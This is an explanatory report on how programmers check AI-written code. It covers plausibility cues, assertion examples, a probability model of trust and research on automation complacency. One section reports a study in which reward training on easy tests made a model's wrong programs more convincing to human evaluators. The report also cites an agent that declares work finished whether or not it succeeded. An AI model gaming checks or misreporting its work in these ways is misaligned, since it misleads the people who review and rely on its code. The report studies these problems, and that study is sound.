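# How programmers check AI-written code: judging by plausibility, and what improves verification

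## What is the difference between code that looks right and code that has been checked?

AI coding tools use large language models to write software from a fragment of existing code or from a request in ordinary language. The simplest kind, code completion, suggests code in the editor as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts it, usually with the Tab key. A chat assistant answers questions in a conversation, and the programmer copies the code across by hand. A coding agent takes one request, then plans the work, edits files, and runs commands and tests on its own before returning a finished result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, describe the move from completion to agents as a redistribution of work. Programmers using completion inspect code piece by piece as they write, while those using an agent often have to judge an implementation that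 they neither wrote nor closely followed.

These tools now write a large part of the world's new software. Between May and July 2026, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers where their previous month's code had come from. On average, they attributed about 47% to agents alone, 38% to their own writing with some AI help, and 27% to their own unaided writing (JetBrains, *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. They are also self-reported, so they are rough. In the same survey, 90% of developers used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily (JetBrains, *AI Coding Agents*, 2026).

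Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI now generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). An engineer can approve a change after spending an hour trying to break it, or after only glancing at tidy code and passing tests.

### Terms

*Verification* means looking for evidence that would be different if the code were wrong. A *plausibility cue* is a feature that makes code seem right without showing that it is, such as tidy style, sensible names, a run without errors or a confident summary from the agent. A programmer can put real effort into checking and still have only plausibility cues, for example after spending twenty minutes scrolling through the code, rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent whether it is sure.

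*Diagnostic evidence* is a test result, an output or a line of reasoning that can expose the particular defect in the code. In one of the programming tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues designed, the agent's code had to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this defect. Nor would testing a cancelled charge, although this is a sensible test because the task includes cancelled charges. A test with one approved charge and an equal refund does expose the defect, because the balance should be zero and is not.

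The refund error is a *silent defect*, an error that triggers no failed test, crash or warning in the checks the programmer has been given. Whether a defect is silent depends on those checks, so adding the test with the equal refund would expose this one.

*Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong. It depends on the outcome, whereas verification is what the programmer does to check the code. Programmers who test carefully still over-rely if they miss a defect and accept the code, while those who accept code without reading it do not over-rely if the code is correct. Studies that count accepted errors therefore measure something different from studies that record checking behaviour, and their results may not agree.

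### Plausible text and plausible behaviour

Code can look right because its names fit the task, its layout follows the usual conventions, and its comments match the request. None of this depends on what the code computes. A programmer could rename every variable to a meaningless letter without changing the output, and a well-named function can still contain a wrong comparison.

Code can also be plausible in its behaviour: it runs, the output looks normal, the supplied tests pass. This is more persuasive, and with better reason, since running code is also one of the main ways of verifying it. What decides the value of a run is what a defective version would have done on the same input. In terms of probability, a result favours "correct" over "defective" by the ratio

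P(result | code correct) / P(result | code defective).

A passing run rules out a defect if the defect would certainly have made the run fail, and is no evidence against it if the defective code would have produced the same result. Most runs fall somewhere between, because the programmer does not know in advance which defect to worry about.

### One assertion, worked through

A *postcondition* is an executable statement of what must be true when a function returns. In Python a programmer can write one with `assert`, which stops the program with an error if the expression after it is false. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) studies whether language models can write postconditions from plain-language descriptions. Part of the appeal is that a programmer could confirm a short statement of intent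 and then have the computer check the code against it.

The function `has_close_elements` takes a list of numbers and a threshold. It should return True if any two of the numbers lie closer together than the threshold, and False otherwise. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, give a language model's answer. With its loop variables renamed to `a` and `b`, and with `ret` standing for whatever the function returned, it is this postcondition:

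```python
assert (not ret) or any(abs(a - b) < threshold for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b)
```

The form "not A or B" is a standard way to write "if A, then B", so this means that if the function returned True, some pair of numbers in the list is closer than the threshold. That sounds like the description of the function. The odd-looking `if a != b` also has an obvious purpose. The two loops pair every number with itself, at a distance of zero, so without a filter any non-empty list would seem to contain a close pair.

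The first fault is in the filter. In the assertion, `a` and `b` are the numbers themselves, so the condition throws out every pair with equal values. It should throw out only the pairs in which both numbers come from the same position in the list. Given the list `[1.0, 1.0]` and threshold 0.5, a correct function returns True, because the distance between the two numbers is zero, which is less than 0.5. But `1.0 != 1.0` is false for every pairing, so the assertion has nothing left to compare. The `any(...)` returns False and the program stops with an error. A programmer who trusts the assertion may then try to fix a function that was already correct.

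The second fault is that the assertion checks nothing when the function returns False, which is half of what the function is for. For `[1.0, 1.2]` with the same threshold, a correct function returns True, and the assertion passes because it finds two unequal numbers 0.2 apart. A broken function that always returns False is wrong on this list, but the assertion still passes, because `not ret` is already true and Python never evaluates the rest of the line. The assertion would pass this broken function on every other list too.

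A version without either fault looks like this:

```python
assert ret == any(abs(numbers[i]-numbers[j]) < threshold
                  for i in range(len(numbers))
                  for j in range(len(numbers)) if i != j)
```

Here `i` and `j` are positions, and `==` means the function must return true when the condition holds and false when it doesn't. The condition roughly restates the whole function, so it is not much shorter to read.

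### What reading, running and targeted testing would have found

BigCode's *HumanEvalPack*, a published set of programming problems, includes this function with two worked examples in its description and seven tests. Adding the faulty assertion to a correct function and going through all nine inputs gives the following results.

| Source | List | Threshold | Correct answer | Faulty assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
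| Example | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 | 0.5 | False | passes, compares nothing |
| Example | 1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0 | 0.3 | True | passes (2.8 and 3.0) |
| Test | 1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2 | 0.3 | True | passes (3.9 and 4.0) |
| Test | same list | 0.05 | False | passes, compares nothing |
| Test | 1.0, 2.0, 5.9, 4.0, 5.0 | 0.95 | True | passes (5.9 and 5.0) |
| Test | same list | 0.8 | False | passes, compares nothing |
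| Test | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0 | 0.1 | True | fails, wrongly |
| Test | 1.1, 2.2, 3.1, 4.1, 5.1 | 1.0 | True | passes (2.2 and 3.1) |
| Test | same list | 0.5 | False | passes, compares nothing |

A programmer who tries one or both of the worked examples sees a pass. Only the list that contains 2.0 twice reveals the first fault. None of the nine inputs reveals the second fault, and correcting the first would not reveal it either, because a correct function would produce no errors for the assertion to miss.

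Reading the code could in principle have found both faults without running anything, and it covers every input at once, which no single run does. But how well it works depends on the question the reader asks. A reader who checks only whether the line resembles the description will find that it does. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, only 17.6% of the programmers who saw an incorrect postcondition for this function recognised it as incorrect. Asking "what if two of the numbers are equal?" exposes the fault, and that reasoning is diagnostic evidence just as a failed test is.

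Running code once on a convenient input gives firmer but much narrower evidence than an impression that the code looks right. The run shows what the code did with that input. It is evidence about anything else only if the input happened to trigger the defect, and a programmer who didn't choose the input with a defect in mind has no particular reason to think it did.

The list `[1.0, 1.0]` is a small, targeted test that settles whether the assertion has the first fault, because a correct assertion and a faulty one must behave differently on it. The hard part is suspecting that equal values might cause trouble, since nobody writes the test without that suspicion. The test doesn't help with the second fault. To find that one, the programmer has to break the function on purpose and check whether the assertion fails.

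Endres and colleagues turned this last idea into a measure. A postcondition is *correct* if a right implementation always satisfies it. That alone is a weak requirement, because the bare expression `true` meets it for any program whatever. So they also collected defective versions of each function, called mutants, and scored each correct postcondition by the share of mutants it catches:

score = (mutants that violate the postcondition on at least one test input) / (all mutants).

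Suppose someone fixes the position fault in the `has_close_elements` assertion but leaves the second fault in, then tries the assertion on two mutants. One is BigCode's own buggy version, which omits the absolute value of the difference. Given 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and a threshold of 0.5, it computes 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0, which is less than 0.5, and wrongly returns True. The assertion fails, as it should, because no pair is that close. The other mutant is the function that always returns False, which the assertion never catches, so the score is 1/2.

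By this measure, a check written by a model can be correct and still catch few bugs. With the best prompt that Endres and colleagues tried, GPT-4 wrote at least one correct postcondition for 96% of 164 Python problems. When they sorted 900 of these postconditions by what they checked, the most common element, found in 47%, was a test of the return value's type, such as whether it is a whole number. Type checks caught an average of 14% of the mutants that came from a model's ordinary mistakes, while postconditions that checked the result against an exact arithmetic value caught 82%.

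Those models are old now, but newer ones show the same gap. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) tested five later models on 420 functions from real Python and Java projects. GPT-5, the strongest of the five on this measure, wrote sets of postconditions that were both correct and complete at most 17% of the time in Python and 43% in Java. A set counts as complete only if it catches every mutant of its function, so one that misses a single mutant may still be useful. For most of the models, though, fewer than half of the sets that passed the tests were complete. A programmer who sees such a set pass knows that it agrees with the code on those tests, but not how many wrong versions of the code would also have passed.

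Checking code can mean reading it to see whether it makes sense, running it on the example at hand, or writing a test for a suspected mistake. This report covers which of these programmers do with AI-written code, and what leads them to check it differently.

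## Why do programmers go by how code looks, and when is that reasonable?

Programmers judged code by its appearance long before AI wrote any of it. Working out the effect of every line is too slow for all but the smallest programs, and in the 1980s the researcher Ruven Brooks proposed a model of what readers do instead. As *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) summarises it, the reader starts with a hypothesis about what the program does and refines it into hypotheses about its parts. The reader is helped by *beacons*, which are fragments of code that signal the presence of a particular structure or operation.

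Suppose a programmer asks for a function that lists prices from cheapest to dearest, and gets this:

```python
def sort_prices(prices):
    for i in range(len(prices)):
        for j in range(len(prices) - 1):
            if prices[j] < prices[j + 1]:
                prices[j], prices[j + 1] = prices[j + 1], prices[j]
    return prices
```

An experienced reader recognises a sort almost at once, because the name mentions sorting and the code swaps neighbouring elements inside two loops, as the simplest sorting routines usually do. But the comparison is the wrong way round. With `<`, the larger prices move forward, so the function lists the most expensive first. The beacons correctly indicate that the function sorts, but they don't help the reader check the `<`, the one character that is wrong.

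According to *Source Code Comprehension* (2023), a review of research on how people understand code, experts seem to use beacons and novices do not. The review also describes an experiment in which eight industrial developers used beacons both to confirm existing hypotheses and to form new ones. They also worked upwards from individual lines. A programmer who has just asked an AI tool for a sorting function already has the hypothesis that the code sorts, and so will mostly use beacons to confirm it.

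Relying on such cues is risky when the reader checks nothing else. A systematic review, *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), found that programmers do not necessarily verify what they infer from them, and that misleading cues have led them to misunderstand code. Ambiguous verbs in method names also make Java programs harder to understand, according to work by Høst and Østvold cited in *On the Structure and Semantics of Identifier Names* (2025). A function named `process_refund`, for instance, might issue a refund, record one, or only check that the customer is entitled to one, and a reader who assumes the wrong meaning will misread every line that calls it.

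### Why readable code earns trust

*Application of the Heuristic-Systematic Model to Computer Code Trustworthiness* (Alarcon, Gamble and colleagues, 2017) applies a theory from research on persuasion to trust in code. The theory distinguishes *systematic* processing, in which people examine the content of a message, from *heuristic* processing, in which they apply a rule of thumb such as "experts are usually right". Applying a rule of thumb takes less effort, and people tend to settle for it unless it leaves them less sure than they feel they need to be.

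The researchers asked professional programmers to assess code for reuse, and varied its readability, organisation and stated source. Readability and source both affected how trustworthy the programmers found the code, and a second, online study largely replicated this. Organisation had a nonlinear effect, so trust did not simply rise with tidiness. The effects on reviewing time in the first study did not reappear in the second, so the two studies do not establish that readable code gets less scrutiny. The ratings and times also do not show whether the more trusting programmers missed more defects.

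Programmers can also distrust code because of its source. In *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020) compared programmers' trust in bug repairs by people and by GenProg, an early automatic repair program. The source of the repair made a significant difference, while comments in the code did not. The programmers made 182 negative and 41 positive remarks about GenProg's repairs, against 111 and 63 about the human ones. Programmers at that time were evidently not inclined to accept machine-written code without scrutiny.

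More recent evidence about AI tools is harder to interpret. *What Needs Attention?* (Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 238 developers at GitHub and Microsoft in early 2024 and found that those who rated the tools' quality higher also trusted them more. But its measure of quality combined presentation with performance and safe coding practice. Developers have good reason to trust a tool that performs well, so the survey cannot show how much presentation alone affected their trust.

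### Why AI weakens the cue

In human-written code, clear structure and correct results often both come from the author understanding the problem. Someone who doesn't know what a function should return will have trouble naming it well. Good names and tidy structure are therefore reasonable, if imperfect, evidence of care.

The connection between how code looks and whether it is correct is looser for a language model. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of existing writing and code. Conventions of naming, layout and commenting recur across millions of files, so the model has many examples to learn from, but whether a given function should subtract refunds depends on the specific request. Likely code is often correct, because most published code more or less works. But the model can choose a sensible name without having understood anything,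 and it can follow the conventions while getting the substance wrong.

Developers then usually train the model further on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. Raters have limited time, and if a wrong answer looks right to them, training rewards it just as it would a correct one.

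Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody sets out to train a deceptive model. For programming, they trained a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, on difficult algorithmic problems. They had too few human ratings to train on, so they first watched how people evaluated programs. The evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward matched human judgements (correlation 0.59) nearly as well as evaluators' judgements matched each other (0.63).

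Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Training raised their approval of the programs by 14.3 percentage points but hardly changed how many were correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the increase wasn't due to less effort.

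The later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students fell back on testing. Some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests they wrote, whereas wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first. In one pair of wrong programs, the more convincing one passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the less convincing one 58.3%. The training therefore made the programs' behaviour more plausible but their code harder to read. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing all the tests, its programs were correct more often, and its wrong ones misled people far less often.

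Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) went through the experiment's code in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to this kind of exploitation. They corrected the bugs in one of the original question-answering experiments and found no support for the original claim. They did not rerun the programming experiment with corrections, but noticed that its training set-up cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. A model given only part of a problem has little chance of learning to solve it, though it may still learn to pass two easy tests. The jump to 47.9% is therefore best taken as a demonstration, on one small model in a flawed set-up, that rewarding a weak check can make errors harder to catch, and not as an estimate for current models.

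### Are AI errors harder to spot than human ones?

Spinellis (2026), in *Why Reviewing AI-Generated Code Is Devilishly Hard*, argues that faults are harder to spot in AI-generated code than in code written by people. People make mistakes in many ways, such as slips, overconfidence and misread specifications, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can probably detect most of the resulting faults. A model produces probable text, so in Spinellis's view even its faulty code looks plausibly correct.

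Spinellis gives no measurements. A fair test would give the same reviewers faulty code from people and from models, matched for task and type of defect, without revealing who wrote what. Wen and colleagues made no such comparison, but some of their observations count against the explanation. Their model already produced probable text before the extra training, yet its wrong programs usually failed the first test, and some contained mistakes that the evaluators could find by eye, such as reading past the end of a list. The faults became convincing only after training that rewarded passing easy tests. Human faults are also selected for looking right, because most programmers run their code and fix whatever looks wrong before anyone else sees it. And if reviewers find faults because they think differently from whoever wrote the code, that should help them at least as much with a model's code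 as with a colleague's.

Some AI faults do fit Spinellis's description. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Part of its grading checks for changes that superficially answer the request but leave or introduce significant functional flaws. For example, a bug may occur in two places when the request mentions only one. A change that fixes only that one looks complete because the other place does not appear among the edited lines. A hurried human could easily make the same mistake.

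Spinellis's other argument is stronger, and it does not depend on AI faults looking distinctive. A programmer who changes an unfamiliar program by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. Someone who approves an AI-written change that has passed the automated tests can wrongly believe they understand it, and nothing in the process will reveal the mistake. Reviewers of a colleague's code have always been in that position, but the colleague at least had to understand the program, whereas when an agent writes the change, it may be that nobody has understood it.

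### How much a good appearance is worth

How far a programmer should trust code that looks right depends on three quantities. Let q be the share of AI output that is correct, a the chance that correct code looks right, and b the chance that wrong code looks right. Of everything the model writes, a share qa is correct and looks it, and a share (1 − q)b is wrong but looks right anyway. The chance that a piece of code is correct, given that it looks right, is therefore

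P(correct | looks right) = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

The numbers in this table are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| Case | q | a | b | P(correct given looks right) | Wrong but convincing, per 100 written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code usually looks wrong | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 4 |
| Wrong code usually looks right | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 16 |
| Same, with a better model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 4 |

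When wrong code usually looks wrong, code that looks right justifies raising the programmer's confidence from 80% to 95%. When wrong code usually looks right, the same appearance justifies an increase to only 83%. With the better model, 96% confidence is justified, but the model's record alone justifies 95%, so the programmer would have had almost as much reason to approve the code without reading it.

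If the better model also leads a team to produce three times as much code, the team gets 12 wrong but convincing pieces instead of 4. To get back to 4 with b still at 0.8, the model would have to be right about 98.3% of the time.

There is also reason to think that b rises as models improve. In the table's first case, 20 pieces in every 100 are wrong, of which 16 look wrong and 4 look right. Suppose an agent now runs its own code and repairs all 16 obvious failures before handing the work over. The share of correct code rises to 96%, but b rises to 1, because only the convincing errors are left. The programmer receives the same 4 convincing errors as before, without the 16 bad pieces that might have prompted a closer look. (A long run of apparent success can itself reduce vigilance.)

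Measurements of b are scarce and differ widely. Wen and colleagues measured rates of 29.6% and 47.9% among people who had run the programs, so people who only glanced at the code would presumably accept faulty programs more often. Only 17.6% of programmers recognised the faulty `has_close_elements` assertion as incorrect, so b could have been as high as 0.82 in that case.

Some cues don't help a programmer tell whether code is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 agent runs on 50 tasks with four models. One model submitted finished work in every trial but solved only 44% of them. Because it submitted its work whether right or wrong, a and b were both 1 for the cue "the agent says it has finished", and the formula gives q. Somebody who knew only that this agent had finished should have been 44% confident in the result.

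### How often current models are right

On FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. In November, the model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) took the top score with 49.1%. These figures are more directly relevant to q than most because maintainers of the open-source projects set the standard, which is whether they would merge the change.

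The score can be lower than the share of acceptable changes, though. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains the scoring method, which the newer version largely keeps. Some criteria are blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. A change that clears them all gets a weighted score for what it did well, which can be less than full marks. A score of 49.1% therefore means that at least 49.1% of changes cleared every blocker.

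Blockers also include problems other than wrong behaviour. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, but it used the function only for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same either way, but the maintainer would have refused the change because a later edit to the function could separate the first line from the rest. If q means only "does what the user asked", it should be higher than the share of changes that a maintainer would merge.

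It also depends heavily on the task. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks of the original FrontierCode, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. That works out to roughly 87% on the easiest 50 tasks, 55% on the middle 50 and 13% on the hardest 50. This gap is very large for the same model under the same kind of grading, though some gap is expected when tasks are sorted by difficulty.

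The standard used to judge code probably matters too. The Decoder's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which judges changes by running tests, and 29.3% on FrontierCode. The tasks differ, so part of the gap may be due to difficulty. But Lu and colleagues cite experiments by the evaluation group METR in which models with high scores on test-based benchmarks often wrote changes that maintainers would not accept.

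In *FrontierCode 1.1*, Epoch AI describes the benchmark's tasks as real, hard open-source issues, so q, the share of code that is correct, is probably higher for everyday requests than the headline scores suggest. The value a programmer assumes for q matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented values, that correct code looks right 95% of the time (a = 0.95) and wrong code looks right 80% of the time (b = 0.8). If q is 0.87, code that looks right is correct 89% of the time, and about 10 of every 100 pieces are wrong but convincing. If q is 0.49, code that looks right is correct 53% of the time, and about 41 of every 100 pieces are wrong but convincing.

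### When light checking is the sensible choice

A programmer who checks lightly may simply be making good use of limited time. Most checks find nothing, and every one of them costs something. On this view it is worth checking only when

P(wrong | looks right) × d × L > C,

where d is the chance that the check finds the defect if there is one, L is the loss avoided by finding it now instead of later, and C is the cost of the check, including any time lost to false alarms.

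For the better model in the table, about 4.2% of the code that looks right is wrong. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and finds half of all defects, and a missed defect adds two hours of work. The expected saving is 0.042 × 0.5 × 120 minutes, or about two and a half minutes, which is less than the check takes, so skipping it is the right decision. The check saves time overall only when a missed defect would add more than about eight hours of work. In billing code, where a missed defect might add a 40-hour week, the expected saving is about 50 minutes, and skipping the check would be careless. It therefore makes sense to check the code for customers' bills and not the code for a throwaway chart, even if both look equally good and come from the same model.

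This argument supports checking less, but it does little to justify relying on a glance or a convenient run. Rerunning the supplied example takes seconds, but it has no benefit when a defect is silent and the example cannot expose it, because d is then zero. A two-minute test aimed at a likely mistake, with the same one-in-two chance of finding a defect, would save about as much time as it takes, even in the case where the ten-minute check did not.

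Programmers need at least a rough idea of these quantities, but ordinary experience is a bad guide to them. In the second case in the table, 20 pieces of code in 100 are wrong and 16 of those look right. A programmer who looks closely only at code that seems odd will find 4 errors in every 100 pieces and may well conclude that the model is right 96% of the time, when it is actually right 80% of the time. The other 16 errors may turn up months later, or be found by somebody else, or never be found. Measurements of programmers' confidence give further reason to doubt that they estimate these risks well.

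The loss from a missed defect can also fall on colleagues, who have to repair it, and customers, who have to live with it, while the programmer who skipped the check saves time. A programmer who weighs only their own time and losses can apply the rule correctly and still check less than their employer would want.

A team can get better estimates by thoroughly checking a random sample of accepted changes, however good they look. If 50 such audits find no defects, the true defect rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 audits with no defects. If the audits catch only half of the defects, both limits double. The estimate also applies only to the model and kind of work audited, and the team may well be using a different model by the time it finishes 300 audits.

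## What does research on automation complacency predict?

Pilots and plant operators supervised machines that were usually right long before programmers did. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people supervise such machines, and they describe two ways in which this supervision fails.

*Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually worked. A programmer might read every line of an agent's first ten changes and only skim the fortieth. *Automation bias* is using an automated recommendation in place of one's own search for evidence. For example, a programmer might read in the agent's summary that the code handles refunds and so never test one. Unlike complacency, automation bias doesn't require a history of success, so it can occur the first time someone uses a tool. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025),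 a review of 35 studies, reports that researchers disagree about how separate the two are and uses the terms interchangeably.

The resulting mistakes also come in two kinds. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automation did not point it out. A *commission error* is following a wrong automated instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. A programmer who relies on the faulty `has_close_elements` assertion may make an omission error by missing a broken function that always returns False, or a commission error by rewriting a correct function after a false alarm. Accepting an agent's defective change has elements of both, since the agent proposed the code and did not warn about the defect.

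### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

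An operator who takes over from automation needs skills that fade without use, and needs more skill than normal because something unusual has gone wrong. The operator also needs a detailed picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. A programmer who has to repair an agent's change across a dozen unfamiliar files starts without that picture. Bainbridge also worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which later generations could not be expected to have.

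Laboratory studies found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms have to do the routine monitoring, which leaves open who would notice if the alarms stopped working.

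If the designers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions by making them again, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. This is very close to judging AI-written code by its plausibility.

Bainbridge also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. A controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Code can do something similar:

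```python
def load_refunds(path):
    try:
        return read_refund_file(path)
    except Exception:
        return []
```

If the file is missing or damaged, this function returns an empty list, and the rest of the program runs as though there were no refunds. Without the `try` and `except`, the program would stop with an error and the programmer would know where to look.

### What the monitoring experiments found

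Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people worked on a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

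After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine had changing reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or changing. The participants were therefore able to notice the failures, but missed them when they had other tasks to do and the routine's reliability stayed constant.

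An experiment with an unaided comparison group helps show how much of this is due to the automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one with 80 students. They kept a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students using it knew that it could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

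On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were, so doubting a tool is evidently not enough to make someone check it.

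The aid still improved overall performance in Skitka's study. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

| Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 12 on which the aid was wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 | −6.19 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

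If each of the 12 events had mattered about 1.8 times as much as each of the others, the gain and the loss would have cancelled out. Similarly, programmers may miss more defects when they use an AI coding tool and still be better off with it, but counting correct results can hide a loss if the missed defects are serious.

### Experience, training and a second person

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and proposed a single model for both problems. In the model, complacency and bias overlap because both depend on how people allocate attention. That allocation depends on the person (such as their attitude to technology), the situation (such as competing tasks) and the automation (such as its reliability). The model also includes feedback: people become more inclined to reduce checking when doing so has no visible bad consequences,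 and less inclined when the automation visibly fails.

A silent defect disrupts this feedback, because the programmer experiences it as another success.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Professionals using language models also seem susceptible. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in diagnosis when the model was wrong.

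The claim about training is a little too strong. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment on both training and teamwork, which Skitka's NASA report describes in more detail. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs on a task like the earlier one. Some learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and some that they must. Some also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

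Learning about the errors reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 after being told to verify. It had no effect on omission errors, possibly because people have no definite moment to remember their training when the aid fails to announce an event, as they do when it gives a wrong instruction. The on-screen prompt had no effect on either type of error, which is a reason to be sceptical of reminders to check AI-written code. Forced pauses demand more of the user and need separate evidence.

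A second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time, so a pair would miss only about 0.6 of the six. The pairs missed far more than that. But the second person also had to work through a sheet of multiplication problems, so the experiment is weak evidence about a colleague whose only job is to look for mistakes. The second checker may also be another AI. Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, warns that agents sharing a model or context can make correlated errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

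### Does bias grow when checking is harder?

In a systematic review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in single tasks as well as in multitasking like that of the flight experiments. In single tasks, it typically occurred where people had to diagnose a problem and where verifying the automation's answer was complex. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the bias is associated with the mental load of a decision, whether or not the person is multitasking. A programmer who concentrates on one change at a time may therefore still be prone to it. Reviewing a large change is a mentally demanding single task, because the programmer has to keep the request, the old behaviour and the new behaviour in mind.

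The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. Lyell and Coiera describe the literature as fragmented, and few of the studies reported whether bias was statistically significant against a control condition. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a later experiment, found that participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong. Contrary to expectation, neither more complex tasks nor interruptions increased these errors. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

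These results may be compatible, because the answer to a complex task is not always difficult to verify. A patient's case can be complicated while the maximum dose of a drug is easy to look up. For code, a prediction based on the difficulty of the check is therefore better than one based on the size of the task, which is only a rough guide to that difficulty. A one-line change to how a program handles time zones may be harder to verify than 300 lines that display a table.

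### Complacency or a sensible use of time?

One objection to the word "complacency" is that missing a failure does not prove someone was careless. People with several things to do cannot watch everything all the time, and it is sensible to look less often at whatever seldom goes wrong. Anyone who does this will miss some failures. To show carelessness, a researcher has to work out how much checking was worthwhile and find that the person did less.

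One way to do this is to apply the previous section's rule for when a check is worth the time. If a missed defect would waste two hours, the ten-minute check that finds half of all defects is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above one in six. If it would waste 40 hours, as in the billing code, the chance need only be above one in 120.

Suppose a programmer starts with no idea how often a new tool is wrong and treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n correct results in a row, the chance that the next one is wrong is 1/(n + 2). Checking stops being worthwhile after about four correct results for the two-hour defect, and after about 118 for the billing code. So a programmer who checks less after a run of correct results may be behaving sensibly, but how much less they check should depend heavily on how serious an error would be. A similar reduction in both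 cases would be evidence of complacency.

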